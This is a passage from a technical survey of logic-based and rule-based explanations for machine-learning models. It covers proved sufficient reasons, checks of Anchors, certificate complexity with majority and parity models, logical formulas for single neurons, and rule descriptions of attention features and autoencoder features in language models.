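In this tree, 8 of the 16 inputs follow a path with at least one superfluous condition. Testing income first reduces the number to 4, but every tree for the loan model has at least one such path. Paths in larger trees can have many more superfluous conditions. Suppose a lender accepts any one of ten documents as proof of identity, and a tree checks for them one at a time. An applicant who has only the tenth document gets a path with ten conditions, nine of which are superfluous because the tenth document is enough on its own. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a general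 result that for any number of features, there is a tree with a path that tests them all when one would have been enough.

Rule lists have the same fault. One of their examples has five features, a to e, and the following rules:

if no a and no b, predict 0; else if a and b and no c, predict 1; else if all five, predict 1; else if a and b and no d, predict 1; else if a and b and no e, predict 1; else predict 0.

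For an input with all five features, the third rule fires and lists five conditions. But "a and b" is sufficient, because an input that lacks c, d or e matches another rule with the same prediction. To notice this, a reader has to check the rules below the one that fired as well as those above it.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested learned decision trees and lists and report that explanations read directly from them often contain significant redundancy. They also argue that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundant paths. They conclude that even "interpretable" models need a program to explain them. Their standard is demanding, since it requires a person to find a reason with no unnecessary conditions by looking at the model. A path with an unnecessary condition is still correct, and most people can follow it. The redundancy matters when readers assume that every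 condition on the path contributed to the result.

For trees, fast algorithms can remove the superfluous conditions. Removing them from lists is harder. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change to an input would alter a list's prediction is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is because a list can encode any logic puzzle so that the list's prediction can change only if the puzzle has a solution.

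### How a solver proves a rule

A *solver* is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements all true, or proves that none exist. To test a rule, it receives a description of the model, the rule's conditions, and the claim that the model's prediction differs from the rule's. Any values it finds are an input that breaks the rule. If it proves that none exist, the rule has no exceptions.

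To test "I and D, therefore approved", the solver looks for a refused applicant with a steady income and low debt. A refusal requires either no steady income, which contradicts I, or high debt and no guarantor, which contradicts D. The statements are therefore inconsistent, and the rule holds for every input. For "I, therefore approved", the solver would return an applicant with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor as a counterexample.

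To find a minimal sufficient reason, a program starts with all of the applicant's features and tries to remove them one at a time. For the applicant with all four advantages, the steps could be:

1. Remove E. The remaining set {I, D, G} still guarantees approval, so E stays out.
2. Remove G. {I, D} still guarantees approval, so G stays out.
3. Remove D. The solver finds a refused applicant with a steady income, so D goes back in.
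4. Remove I. The solver finds a refused applicant with low debt, so I goes back in.

The result is {I, D}. One pass is enough, because a set that does not guarantee the prediction cannot guarantee it after getting smaller. If the program had tried to remove D before G, it would have returned {I, G}. The explanation the applicant receives can therefore depend on the order of the columns in a table.

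The same test works for neural networks, but they take longer to describe. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) uses networks in which each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Each unit can be described by a few linear inequalities and one yes/no variable for whether it is active. Solvers that factories and airlines use for planning can handle this mix of numerical and yes/no variables.

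### Checking the rules that Anchors finds

A solver can also check rules that other methods produce. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) did this for Anchors, which accepts rules based on sampled inputs. The study used 24 public datasets, in 62 versions that divided numbers into different intervals, and trained three kinds of model on each version: rule lists, boosted trees, and neural networks whose weights can take only two values. A rule counted as correct if the model made the rule's prediction for every possible input that met its conditions.

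On average, 76 per cent of the rules for lists were wrong, as were 86 per cent of those for boosted trees and 93 per cent of those for neural networks. These results agree with earlier checks by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) and Ignatiev (2020).

These figures show how often a reader would be mistaken in treating an anchor as a guarantee, not that the rules were wrong for most inputs. An anchor with a precision of 0.97 may be as accurate as claimed, but a single exception anywhere makes it incorrect by this test. The test also favors long explanations, because a set with more features is more likely to be sufficient. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had a failure rate of only 27 to 51 per cent, but Yu and colleagues counted every feature with a weight in favor of the prediction as part of the SHAP explanation, which usually makes it much longer than an anchor.

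Another objection is that many of the inputs that break the rules could never occur. In the census data, for instance, a solver may generate a husband who has never been married. Yu and colleagues therefore extracted background rules from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the person is married". They kept only rules that had no exceptions in the training data, and on new data each rule held in about 99 per cent of cases on average. They then repeated the check, ignoring any input that violated a background rule.

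| Model | Anchors' rules wrong, all inputs | Anchors' rules wrong, inputs that fit the background rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists | 76.0% | 26.2% |
| Boosted trees | 86.2% | 27.0% |
| Neural networks | 93.4% | 29.9% |

Most of the exceptions were therefore combinations that we would have no reason to expect from the data. But more than a quarter of the rules failed on inputs that looked possible. Yu and colleagues also found that the great majority of the correct rules were not minimal, so Anchors often includes conditions that aren't needed to guarantee the prediction.

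### What background knowledge does to a reason

The same background rules shorten proved reasons, because they leave fewer inputs that could be counterexamples. For the census data, the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's prediction had an average of 7.5 features without background rules and 3.0 with them. For a rule list that predicted reoffending, the average fell from 9.5 to 5.6.

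Contrastive reasons become longer with background knowledge, because without it they can recommend changes that lead to an impossible person. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship entry is "not in family". Changing his marital status to "married" reverses the prediction. But under a background rule, men who are not in a family are separated, so nobody could have the changed record. The contrastive reason that respects this rule includes both marital status and relationship.

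Background knowledge can turn a feature that the model ignores into a sufficient reason for its prediction. In the lender's records from the previous section, everyone with long employment also had a steady income and low debt. If a program uses this pattern as background knowledge, {E} becomes a minimal sufficient reason for approval. The solver proves that long employment implies approval, although the model ignores employment. The proof is valid, but it combines a fact about the model with a pattern in the records, as Anchors did when it sampled only from matching records.

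The background rules may also fail on new cases. Yu and colleagues extracted about 2,000 of them per dataset on average. If 1,000 rules each had exceptions in one per cent of cases, a new case would break ten of them on average, and the proof would not cover that case. Yu and colleagues partly address this by removing background rules one at a time and repeating the proof to find which ones an explanation depends on. A reader can then reject the explanation "long employment, therefore approved" after seeing that it relies on a link between employment, income and debt.

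### Proved rules with ranges

For numerical features, a sufficient reason can be correct but almost useless, because its conditions fix each feature at its exact value in the input, as in "height 180 cm and age 56". Rocha Filho and colleagues widen these conditions into ranges, such as a height from 175 to 185 cm and an age from 50 to 60, using a solver to ensure that the prediction stays the same throughout.

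An earlier method widened each range step by step, calling the solver each time. It was slow with small steps and stopped too early with large ones. Rocha Filho and colleagues' first method, Onestep, instead uses an optimizer to find how far each limit can move before the range includes an input with a different prediction.

The order of the features matters here too. In the earlier example, an applicant with a debt of $2,000 requests a loan of $2,000, and the model approves applicants whose debt and loan total less than $5,000. If the program widens the debt condition as far as possible, to "debt below $3,000", the loan condition can't extend beyond $2,000. If it stops at a debt of $2,500, the loan can also go up to almost $2,500, and the rule covers a slightly larger area. The second method, Twostep, limits the early expansions to leave room for the later ones. On 12 datasets, with support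 vector machines and neural networks as the models, it covered up to 72.6 per cent more cases than Onestep and took about 56 per cent longer.

For networks that classify images, proofs usually cover only small changes to the image. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) select the pixels most likely to turn one particular answer into another, such as "stop" into "60 kph" for a traffic sign. They then prove that changing those pixels by up to a set amount cannot cause this mistake. They consider one dangerous mistake at a time because verification takes a lot of computation. A large sticker on the sign could exceed the changes covered by the proof.

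### Long reasons and hard searches

A rule that guarantees the prediction for every input it covers often needs more conditions than people can use. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the smallest sufficient reasons for predictions about reoffending had between six and ten features on average, depending on the model. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological research finding that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

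Choosing the shortest reason helps, but a minimal reason need not be the shortest. Suppose an applicant has no steady income, does not have low debt, and has no guarantor. Both {I} (income) and {D, G} (debt and guarantor) are minimal sufficient reasons for the refusal, but {I} has one feature instead of two. Removing features one at a time can produce either reason.

Finding the shortest reason is much harder than finding a minimal one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarize what theorists have proved about this:

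| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | fast | NP-hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-hard) |

*NP-hard* problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Contrastive reasons are easy to find in a tree, because a program can go through all the paths to another prediction and count the features on which the applicant differs from each path. For sufficient reasons, the program then has to find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive reason. Finding such a set, called a smallest hitting set, is a classic NP-hard problem. A neural network has no paths to list, and the program must find a small set of features such that no values of the remaining features change the prediction. Even checking one candidate set is hard.

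Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, warns against reading such results as proof that the task is hopeless. The results describe the worst case, and modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. The running times that Yu and colleagues reported support this for small models. Finding a minimal sufficient reason took an average of 2 milliseconds for a rule list, 80 for boosted trees and 196 for a neural network, while Anchors took 3,800, 351 and 11,384 milliseconds respectively. Their boosted models had 25 shallow trees per class, and the widest layer in their networks had 64 units. These results are evidence that proofs are practical for models of the size that lenders and hospitals often use with tables, but they don't show whether proofs are practical for networks with billions of weights.

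### Reasons that hold most of the time

One way to shorten explanations is to accept some exceptions. Bassan and colleagues define a *probabilistic sufficient reason* as a set S for which

P(f(z) = f(v), given that z has the same values as v on S) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input and δ is a threshold chosen by the user. With δ = 1, and every input possible, this is the strict definition again. With a lower threshold, it is the precision requirement of Anchors for rules that use the input's exact values. In the loan model with all inputs equally likely, {I} has a probability of 0.75 for an approved applicant, so it meets a threshold of 0.7.

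The explanations become shorter but harder to compute exactly. For an applicant with a steady income, low debt and no guarantor, {I} passes the threshold of 0.7, but {I, G}, which adds the lack of a guarantor, has a probability of only 0.5 and fails. With strict reasons, a set that fails rules out all of its subsets, so one pass of removals is enough. With probabilistic reasons, a smaller set can pass after a larger one has failed, so a program can't stop at the first failure. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that even finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard for decision trees, although finding a minimal strict one is fast.

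The problem becomes easier when the explanation covers the whole model. Koriche and Bounia define the *global relevance* of a set K of features as the probability that the model gives the same prediction to two random inputs that agree on K. To calculate it for steady income, we draw an applicant at random and then a second one with the same income status. If neither has a steady income, the model refuses both, so the decisions always agree. If both have one, the model approves each with a probability of 3/4, so the decisions agree with a probability of (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. The global relevance of steady income is the average of 1 and 0.625, or about 0.81.

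| Features on which the two applicants agree | Global relevance |
|---|---|
| none | 0.53 |
| E | 0.53 |
| D | 0.56 |
| D and G | 0.63 |
| I | 0.81 |
| I and D | 0.88 |
| I and D and G | 1.00 |

A global reason of this kind is a list of features, not a rule, so it shows that income and debt largely determine the decision but not which values lead to approval. As a local reason, {I, D} guarantees the approval of a particular applicant, but its global relevance is below 1 because the model's decision on someone with a steady income and high debt still depends on the guarantor.

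Global reasons are easier to find than local ones because they average over all inputs. Adding a feature can lower the probability for one applicant, but Bassan and colleagues prove that it never lowers the average, so a program can again remove features one at a time. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this finds a minimal global reason in reasonable time for any model, including a neural network that the program can only query. Bassan and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed dataset, a fast method can find a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, whereas no such guarantee is possible for local reasons.

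Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. With 30 yes/no features, 10,000 records cover at most 0.001 per cent of them, and a model may behave differently on the rest. Their method covers all inputs, assuming that the features are independent and that every value has some chance of occurring. The user sets the maximum number k of features in the explanation. With high probability, the method returns a set of features whose global relevance is within a chosen error ε of the best possible.

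The method codes approval as +1 and refusal as −1 and expresses the model as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on one group of features. The squared weights add up to 1. The global relevance of K is one half plus half the sum of the squared weights for all groups inside K. In the loan model, steady income (I) alone has a squared weight of 9/16. The constant term, low debt (D), the guarantor (G) and the four combinations of two or three features have 1/16 each. For {I, D}, the squared weights of the constant, I, D and their combination add up to 12/16, so the relevance is 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875, as in the table.

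With many features there are too many groups to check, so the algorithm goes through the features one at a time. At each step it estimates the total squared weight of all the groups that share the same choices so far, and drops those with a small total. Only a few can have a large total, because the squared weights of all the groups add up to 1. This makes the method practical for many features as long as k is small. The running time depends on (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can have. For yes/no features and an error of 0.1, this factor is 1,600 when k is 2 and ten billion when k is 5.

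Koriche and Bounia compared their method with a greedy one that adds the most useful feature at each step. Their method found the best set more often on neural networks, especially as k increased. A greedy search can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if a model approves applicants who have exactly one of two forms on file, knowing about only one form doesn't help predict the decision, so the search may never select either one. The main weakness of Koriche and Bounia's method is its assumption of independence, which allows the impossible combinations that Yu and colleagues excluded with background rules.

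### Necessary conditions

A model may make the same prediction even when a given sufficient reason doesn't hold. "I and D" guarantees approval, but some people with high debt get approval through a guarantor. A condition is *necessary* for a prediction if the model never makes the prediction without it. In the loan model, a steady income is the only necessary condition for approval. No single condition is necessary for refusal, because the refused applicants include people with and without each of the four features. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can always produce an explanation made up of such necessary conditions, because some classes have none.

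They also define necessity for a single input, which is stricter than a contrastive reason. A contrastive reason requires that some change to its features alters the prediction, while a necessary reason requires that the prediction changes whenever all its values are replaced. In their example, a program chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favorite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. It would recommend the beach to the same friend in hot weather, so the weather is a contrastive reason. But it would still recommend the cinema in mild weather, so the weather is not a necessary reason. The loan model's features are yes/no, so each value has only one replacement, and every minimal contrastive reason is also necessary.

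No conjunction is both necessary and sufficient for a loan approval, because the exact condition is "I and (D or G)". Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, measure how close a rule comes. They adapt the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, a quantity that Judea Pearl introduced for causes that are either present or absent. For a rule, they multiply the share of inputs inside it that have the prediction by the share of inputs outside it that do not. With all 16 loan inputs equally likely, the scores are:

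| Conditions for "approve" | Approved inside | Refused outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0.23 |
| D | 4/8 | 6/8 | 0.38 |
| I and D and E | 2/2 | 10/14 | 0.71 |
| I | 6/8 | 8/8 | 0.75 |
| I and D | 4/4 | 10/12 | 0.83 |

Unlike precision, the score penalizes superfluous conditions. Adding E to "I and D" leaves precision at 1 but moves two approved inputs outside the rule. "I" is perfectly necessary but not sufficient, while "I and D" is perfectly sufficient but not necessary. The score alone doesn't show this difference, so anyone using it is better off seeing both factors. The ranking also depends on the population. If nine applicants in ten have low debt, half have a steady income and half have a guarantor, all independently, the two rules are almost tied at 0.950 and 0.955.

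Chen and colleagues describe the score as causal and say explicitly that it concerns causes of the model's output. It does not measure whether low debt makes people repay their loans. Even as a claim about the model, the score should be interpreted with care, because they estimate it by drawing whole inputs from the data, some inside the rule and some outside, and recording the model's outputs. In the lender's records, "E" covers exactly the same people as "I and D", so both rules score 1 × 2/3 = 0.67, although changing only the employment entry would never change a decision.

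## Behaviour that short conjunctions describe badly

At most two conditions are enough to guarantee any decision of the loan model, but some models have no such short rules, however good the search. Complexity theorists call a sufficient reason a *certificate*, and *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) notes that the two terms mean the same thing. Each input has a smallest certificate, and *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) defines a function's *certificate complexity* as the largest size of these smallest certificates over all inputs. If it is high, at least one prediction has no short rule without exceptions.

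The following table compares the loan model with four others, assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

| The model says yes when | Certificate complexity | Rules needed to cover every yes | Best precision with two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and (D or G) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| at least 3 of 5 features are present | 3 | 10 | 0.875 |
| at least 51 of 101 features are present | 51 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.58 |
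| an odd number of 5 features are present | 5 | 16 | 0.5 |
| an odd number of 101 features are present | 101 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 |

### Majorities

A model might output yes when at least three of five features are present. Any three present features guarantee a yes, but no two do, so describing the model exactly takes 10 rules with three conditions each, one for each way to choose three features from five. None of these rules can be dropped, because an input with exactly three features present satisfies only one of them. The model is still fairly easy to approximate. A rule that predicts yes when two particular features are present is right for seven of the eight combinations of the other three features, and wrong only when all three are absent.

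With 101 features, a rule needs 51 conditions to guarantee a prediction, and shorter rules are poor approximations. If five particular features are present, the probability of a yes rises from 0.5 to only about 0.70. A rule needs 16 conditions to reach the usual anchor threshold of 0.95, and it then covers one input in 65,536.

Many real models, such as logistic regression and boosted stumps, resemble this one because they add up many weak signals and compare the total with a cut-off. How well short rules describe such a model depends on how unequal the weights are. Suppose one feature counts for 40 votes, 61 others count for one vote each, and a yes still takes 51 votes. A guarantee based on the heavy feature also needs 11 of the others, so it has 12 conditions. But a rule that uses only the heavy feature is wrong for only about one in 20 million of the inputs it covers. *Provably efficient,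 succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which the only certificate without exceptions names every feature, but a short certificate has an error of one per cent.

### Odd and even

A *parity* model outputs yes when the number of present features is odd. Any conjunction that leaves out at least one feature has a precision of exactly one half, because the inputs that satisfy it form pairs that differ only in an omitted feature, and each pair has one odd count and one even count. With 101 features, even a rule with 100 conditions predicts no better than chance.

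Suppose a model predicts "yes" when an odd number of its n binary features are on. A rule without exceptions has to name every feature, so it covers only one input. Half of the 2ⁿ inputs have an odd count, so an exact description needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, which is 16 for five features and more than half a billion for 30. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) states the well-known results for rule length and number of rules as theorems for a proof-checking program.

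Allowing errors helps, but the rule set can still be large. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives a bound that allows a quarter of the answers to be wrong. One way to reach it is to split the features into two halves and answer yes if either half has an odd count. This is wrong only when both counts are odd, since their sum is then even. For 30 features, it takes 32,768 rules with 15 conditions each. Each rule alone has a precision of one half. The set does better because its rules overlap on the wrong answers and its "no" answers are always right.

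Contrastive reasons for parity are as short as possible, since changing any one feature reverses the answer.

Majority and parity can each be described in one English sentence. They are hard to describe only when the description is limited to conjunctions of the given features, and each would need just one new condition, such as "the count is odd" for parity. A list of weights with a cut-off describes the majority model perfectly but fails on parity, where the weighted sum that fits best over all inputs gives every feature a weight of zero.

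Searches that add one condition at a time also do badly on parity. For the earlier model, which approves applicants who have exactly one of two forms on file, two conditions are enough. But if the application has 28 other features, a simple greedy search that breaks ties at random ends up with about 11 on average. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* makes the general point that the greedy search in Anchors can return a rule that names a large share of the features for a model with a certificate complexity of 2.

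### When real inputs are simpler

These calculations treat all inputs as equally likely, but real inputs may occupy only a small and much simpler part of the space. Suppose the 101 features are signs of an illness, and half of all patients are ill. Each sign is present in 90 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones, independently within each group. A model that outputs yes when at least 51 signs are present separates the two groups almost perfectly. The presence of any two chosen signs predicts a yes with a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.58 when all inputs are equally likely, and this rule covers 41 per cent of patients.

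This reply explains why background rules made the solver's reasons for census predictions so much shorter, but it does not work for every function. Among the same patients, the number of signs is odd about half of the time, whichever few signs we already know. Parity becomes easy to describe with a short rule only if the data vary very little, for instance if all but two features are the same in every record.

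The short rule also becomes unreliable when the inputs change. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards for matching a human concept with the inputs that activate part of a network. *Separation* requires the match to hold only on the data, while *approximation* also counts errors in the surrounding space, where there may be no data. A match can meet the first standard and still cover large empty regions, which limits what we can infer from it about new kinds of input. In the patient example, the two-sign rule works very well on the existing data but becomes unreliable for a new patient who has those two signs and no others.

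### Formulas for single neurons

The same problem arises inside neural networks. A *neuron* is a unit that computes one number, its *activation*, from the numbers it receives. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried to use logical formulas over labelled concepts to describe when a neuron is active. They studied 512 neurons near the output of a network that recognizes scenes, such as bathrooms or swimming holes. The formulas used 1,105 concepts that annotators had marked pixel by pixel in a separate set of pictures.

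Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active wherever its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They scored a formula by its *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels that both the neuron and the formula pick out, divided by the number that at least one of them picks out. Their beam search extended the ten best formulas at each step with "and", "or" and "not".

The average IoU was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 per cent but from a very low base. Longer formulas added little. If a neuron and its formula each pick out 1,000 pixels, they share about 111 of them at an IoU of 0.059 and about 180 at 0.099.

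A longer formula describes neuron 106 better than a single concept does. The best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The formula with ten concepts has an IoU of 0.17. It lists bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, and excludes football fields and railings, which shows that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. However, the formula is mainly a list of alternatives joined by "or", so it amounts to many short rules instead of one.

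Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 per cent were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the meaningful neurons, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One such neuron had the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape", and Mu and Andreas interpreted it as a detector of vertical rails. Nobody had annotated vertical rails, so the formula could only be a list of things that have them.

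They also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For this network, the fit was still improving with more than 30 concepts. A good score also did not always make a neuron easier to understand. One of the best scores among their examples, 0.586, went to a formula that required a noun in the first sentence and excluded a few words such as "sleeping" from the second, yet they labelled the neuron "unclear". Nearly every pair of sentences meets those conditions, so the formula probably scored well because the neuron was active most of the time.

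Beam search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, avoid this by discarding formulas on the same principle as CORELS, using an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. Their search is guaranteed to find the best formula of the permitted length and form. When concepts could overlap, the two searches returned different formulas for 9, 23 and 39 per cent of neurons in three networks. The differences in fit were small. Among the neurons of the first network where the formulas differed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 with beam search to 0.077, so beam search is not the main cause of the low scores.

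Two formulas can also fit equally well but mean different things. For one neuron, the older search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But none of the pictures showed a ball pit in a dining room, so this was untested. The optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which has the same IoU and doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

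Other researchers have loosened the method's requirements. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) fits formulas to several ranges of activation instead of only the highest. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the original method needs pictures with every region labelled. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses this limit by replacing human annotations with ones a model produces, which also lets users add their own concepts.

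### Rules for attention features

Language models pose a harder problem, since their predictions often depend on relations between words that are far apart. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a component called an *attention head* divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and combines information from them in those proportions.

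The rules concern *features* that a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, extracts from the model. The autoencoder learns to rewrite the model's long lists of internal numbers as sums of a few items from a large dictionary, and these items are the features. They have no labels, so researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues consider this method subjective and often misleading. They instead derived rules from the model's weights, expressing each feature of a head's output in terms of the features of the head's input.

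Two numbers matter for this. The *value score* v(k) measures how strongly input feature k promotes the output feature when the head attends to a token that has k. The *attention score* s(q, k) measures how strongly feature q at the current token draws attention to a token with feature k. If fₖ(i) is the activation of feature k at token i, the activation of the output feature at token t is

σ( Σᵢ aₜᵢ Σₖ fₖ(i) v(k) ),

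where σ typically turns negative totals into zero, and the attention share aₜᵢ is proportional to exp( Σ f_q(t) fₖ(i) s(q, k) ), summed over all pairs of q and k. The formula leaves out a small remainder that the autoencoder cannot reproduce.

Friedman and colleagues read three forms of rule from this formula.

| Form | When the output feature is active | Example from GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram rule | the current token has q and an earlier one has k | "If", later followed by "then" |
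| Absence rule | as above, unless a distractor is also present | "://" followed by "com", unless "twitter" also appears |
| Counting rule | depends on how often something occurs | higher activation when "games" appears several times |

In the "twitter" example, the distractor has a value score of −0.007, compared with +0.119 for "://", so it hardly pushes the output feature down directly. But its attention score is higher (0.097 compared with 0.079), and because attention shares must add up to 1, it takes attention away from "://". Someone reading the texts that activate this feature most would see web addresses but no sign of the exception.

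The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which allows about 600 million pairs for each output feature. The extraction method narrows these down in three steps:

1. Select the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, select the 100 features that draw the most attention to it, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring on sample texts how much the output feature changes when the pair's attention score changes slightly.

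The top pairs form the description, which predicts that the output feature is active if the text matches any pair. The description is therefore a set of rules with two conditions each.

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each attention head and tested whether the rules could distinguish texts that strongly activated a feature from texts that did not activate it at all. They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. In the first layer, a single pair sometimes explains most of a feature's behavior, as with "If" and "then". Another first-layer feature, which responds to texts about cars, needs several pairs, such as "vehicle" with "cruise" and "truck" with "seat". Ranking pairs by their measured effect identified more of the active cases with fewer rules, but produced more false alarms. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules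 fitted them less well.

A hundred rules are far too many to read as one explanation. The test was also lenient, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. It used equal numbers of active and inactive cases, whereas most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active at one token in 100, and its rules detect 90 per cent of the active cases but also match 10 per cent of the others. Their precision is 0.9 in a balanced test but about 0.08 in ordinary text, where inactive tokens are much more common. The test also used the strongest active cases, and it gave a rule set that never predicted activity a precision of 1 by convention.

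Absence rules were common. Friedman and colleagues checked only each feature's top pair for a distractor, using the weights. They found one for more than a quarter of features in the first layer, by the lower of their two figures, and for a majority of features overall. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. To confirm the effect in the first layer, they inserted the distracting token at the start of matching texts. Activation fell with each added copy, up to four.

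Counting rules are hard to describe briefly for the same reason as the majority model. Whether one word occurs more often than another in a 64-token text depends on all 64 tokens, so no small subset determines the answer. Friedman and colleagues found only isolated examples of such rules and did not extract them systematically. Their method also doesn't cover two other kinds of feature. In the first, several features of the same two tokens have opposing effects on attention, so the outcome depends on their balance. In the second, different features control where the head attends and what it takes from there. An example would be a feature that responds to an adjective just before the current token, because position determines the attention and meaning determines the value.

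The rules are also easiest to read in the first layer, where each input feature corresponds to particular tokens. In higher layers, the conditions are unnamed features that need rules of their own, so the descriptions get longer with every layer.

### Rules of at most twenty words

Researchers can also ask a language model to describe a feature in free text, rather than build formulas from a fixed vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues tested this on features from 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 30 tokens that activated a feature and 30 that did not, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. The model could also answer that there was no clear pattern. The inactive tokens matched the active ones in length, frequency and whether they were English words, so a rule could not succeed on those properties alone. In a separate query,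 they gave the model only the rule and a new set of tokens, and asked it to pick out those that satisfied the rule.

The model proposed a rule for 79 per cent of randomly chosen features, but only 26 per cent of the features had a rule that passed the test on new tokens. About two thirds of the proposed rules therefore failed, although they had seemed to fit the examples. To pass, a rule needed a *balanced accuracy* of at least 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active tokens that the rule accepts and the share of inactive tokens that it rejects. The result depends on the model as well as the features, and a better model might write rules that pass more often.

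Passing a test on new tokens is not conclusive either. Zhang and colleagues also chose a feature to represent each letter of the alphabet, taking the smallest one that was active for at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with that letter. They measured the rules by their *F1 score*, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A rule for the letter "b" scored 0.93 on new tokens but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary. Like other balanced tests, the set of new tokens contained fixed numbers from each group instead of the real proportions, which favored rules that were too broad. Simple descriptions written by people, such as "contains the letter", did no better on the whole vocabulary.

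Combining features sometimes made them easier to describe. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that were active together unusually often. For 31 per cent of the pairs, the model could describe the tokens that activated both features with an F1 above 0.7. For instance, one feature responded to forms of "add" and its translations, and another to verbs of arranging and sorting. Together they picked out verbs for adding, inserting or deleting, with an F1 of 0.94. Rules for tokens that activated one feature but not the other were no better than chance, which suggests that absence rules may be hard to put into words.

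### Using a rule that fits only partly

When a rule fits only partly, a single score does not show which inferences it supports. In just over half of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, the feature for a letter was active for nearly all the tokens starting with that letter (typically 97 per cent), but it was active for about 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter. The rule "if the token starts with b, the feature is active" would then have a precision of about 0.97 and a recall of about 0.36. Someone who sees a token starting with "b" can safely predict that the feature is active, but should not infer the first letter from an active feature, since only about a third of the tokens that activate it start with "b". The feature also responds to tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", where the letter comes later.

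A formula that fits a neuron poorly can still help locate errors. Mu and Andreas found a neuron described by "(water or river) and not blue" that contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the network changed its answer to "grotto", as did several other networks trained on the same pictures. In the sentence task, a neuron for "nobody" counted towards "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered that this contradicted a sentence about three women preparing a meal. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often changes based on a formula produce the predicted errors. The evidence for the errors comes from the changed answers, since the formulas only suggested which changes to try.

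A poor fit is only weak evidence that a feature has no simple description. The vertical-rails neuron had a simple description, but the vocabulary didn't include the word needed to express it.

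## Patterns compared with causal rules

A causal rule predicts the result of an experiment in which someone creates a condition, for example by making the water in a picture blue and checking whether a network changes its answer. A pattern only describes cases in which the condition already held.

Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken (2020), in *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules*, define the effect of a rule with conditions C on an outcome y as

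e(C) = P(y | do(C)) − P(y | do(not C)).

In Judea Pearl's notation, do(C) means that someone intervenes to make C true. The rule's precision is P(y | C), the share of cases with outcome y among those where C happens to be true. This can differ from P(y | do(C)) because cases that meet the conditions without intervention may also be unusual in other ways.

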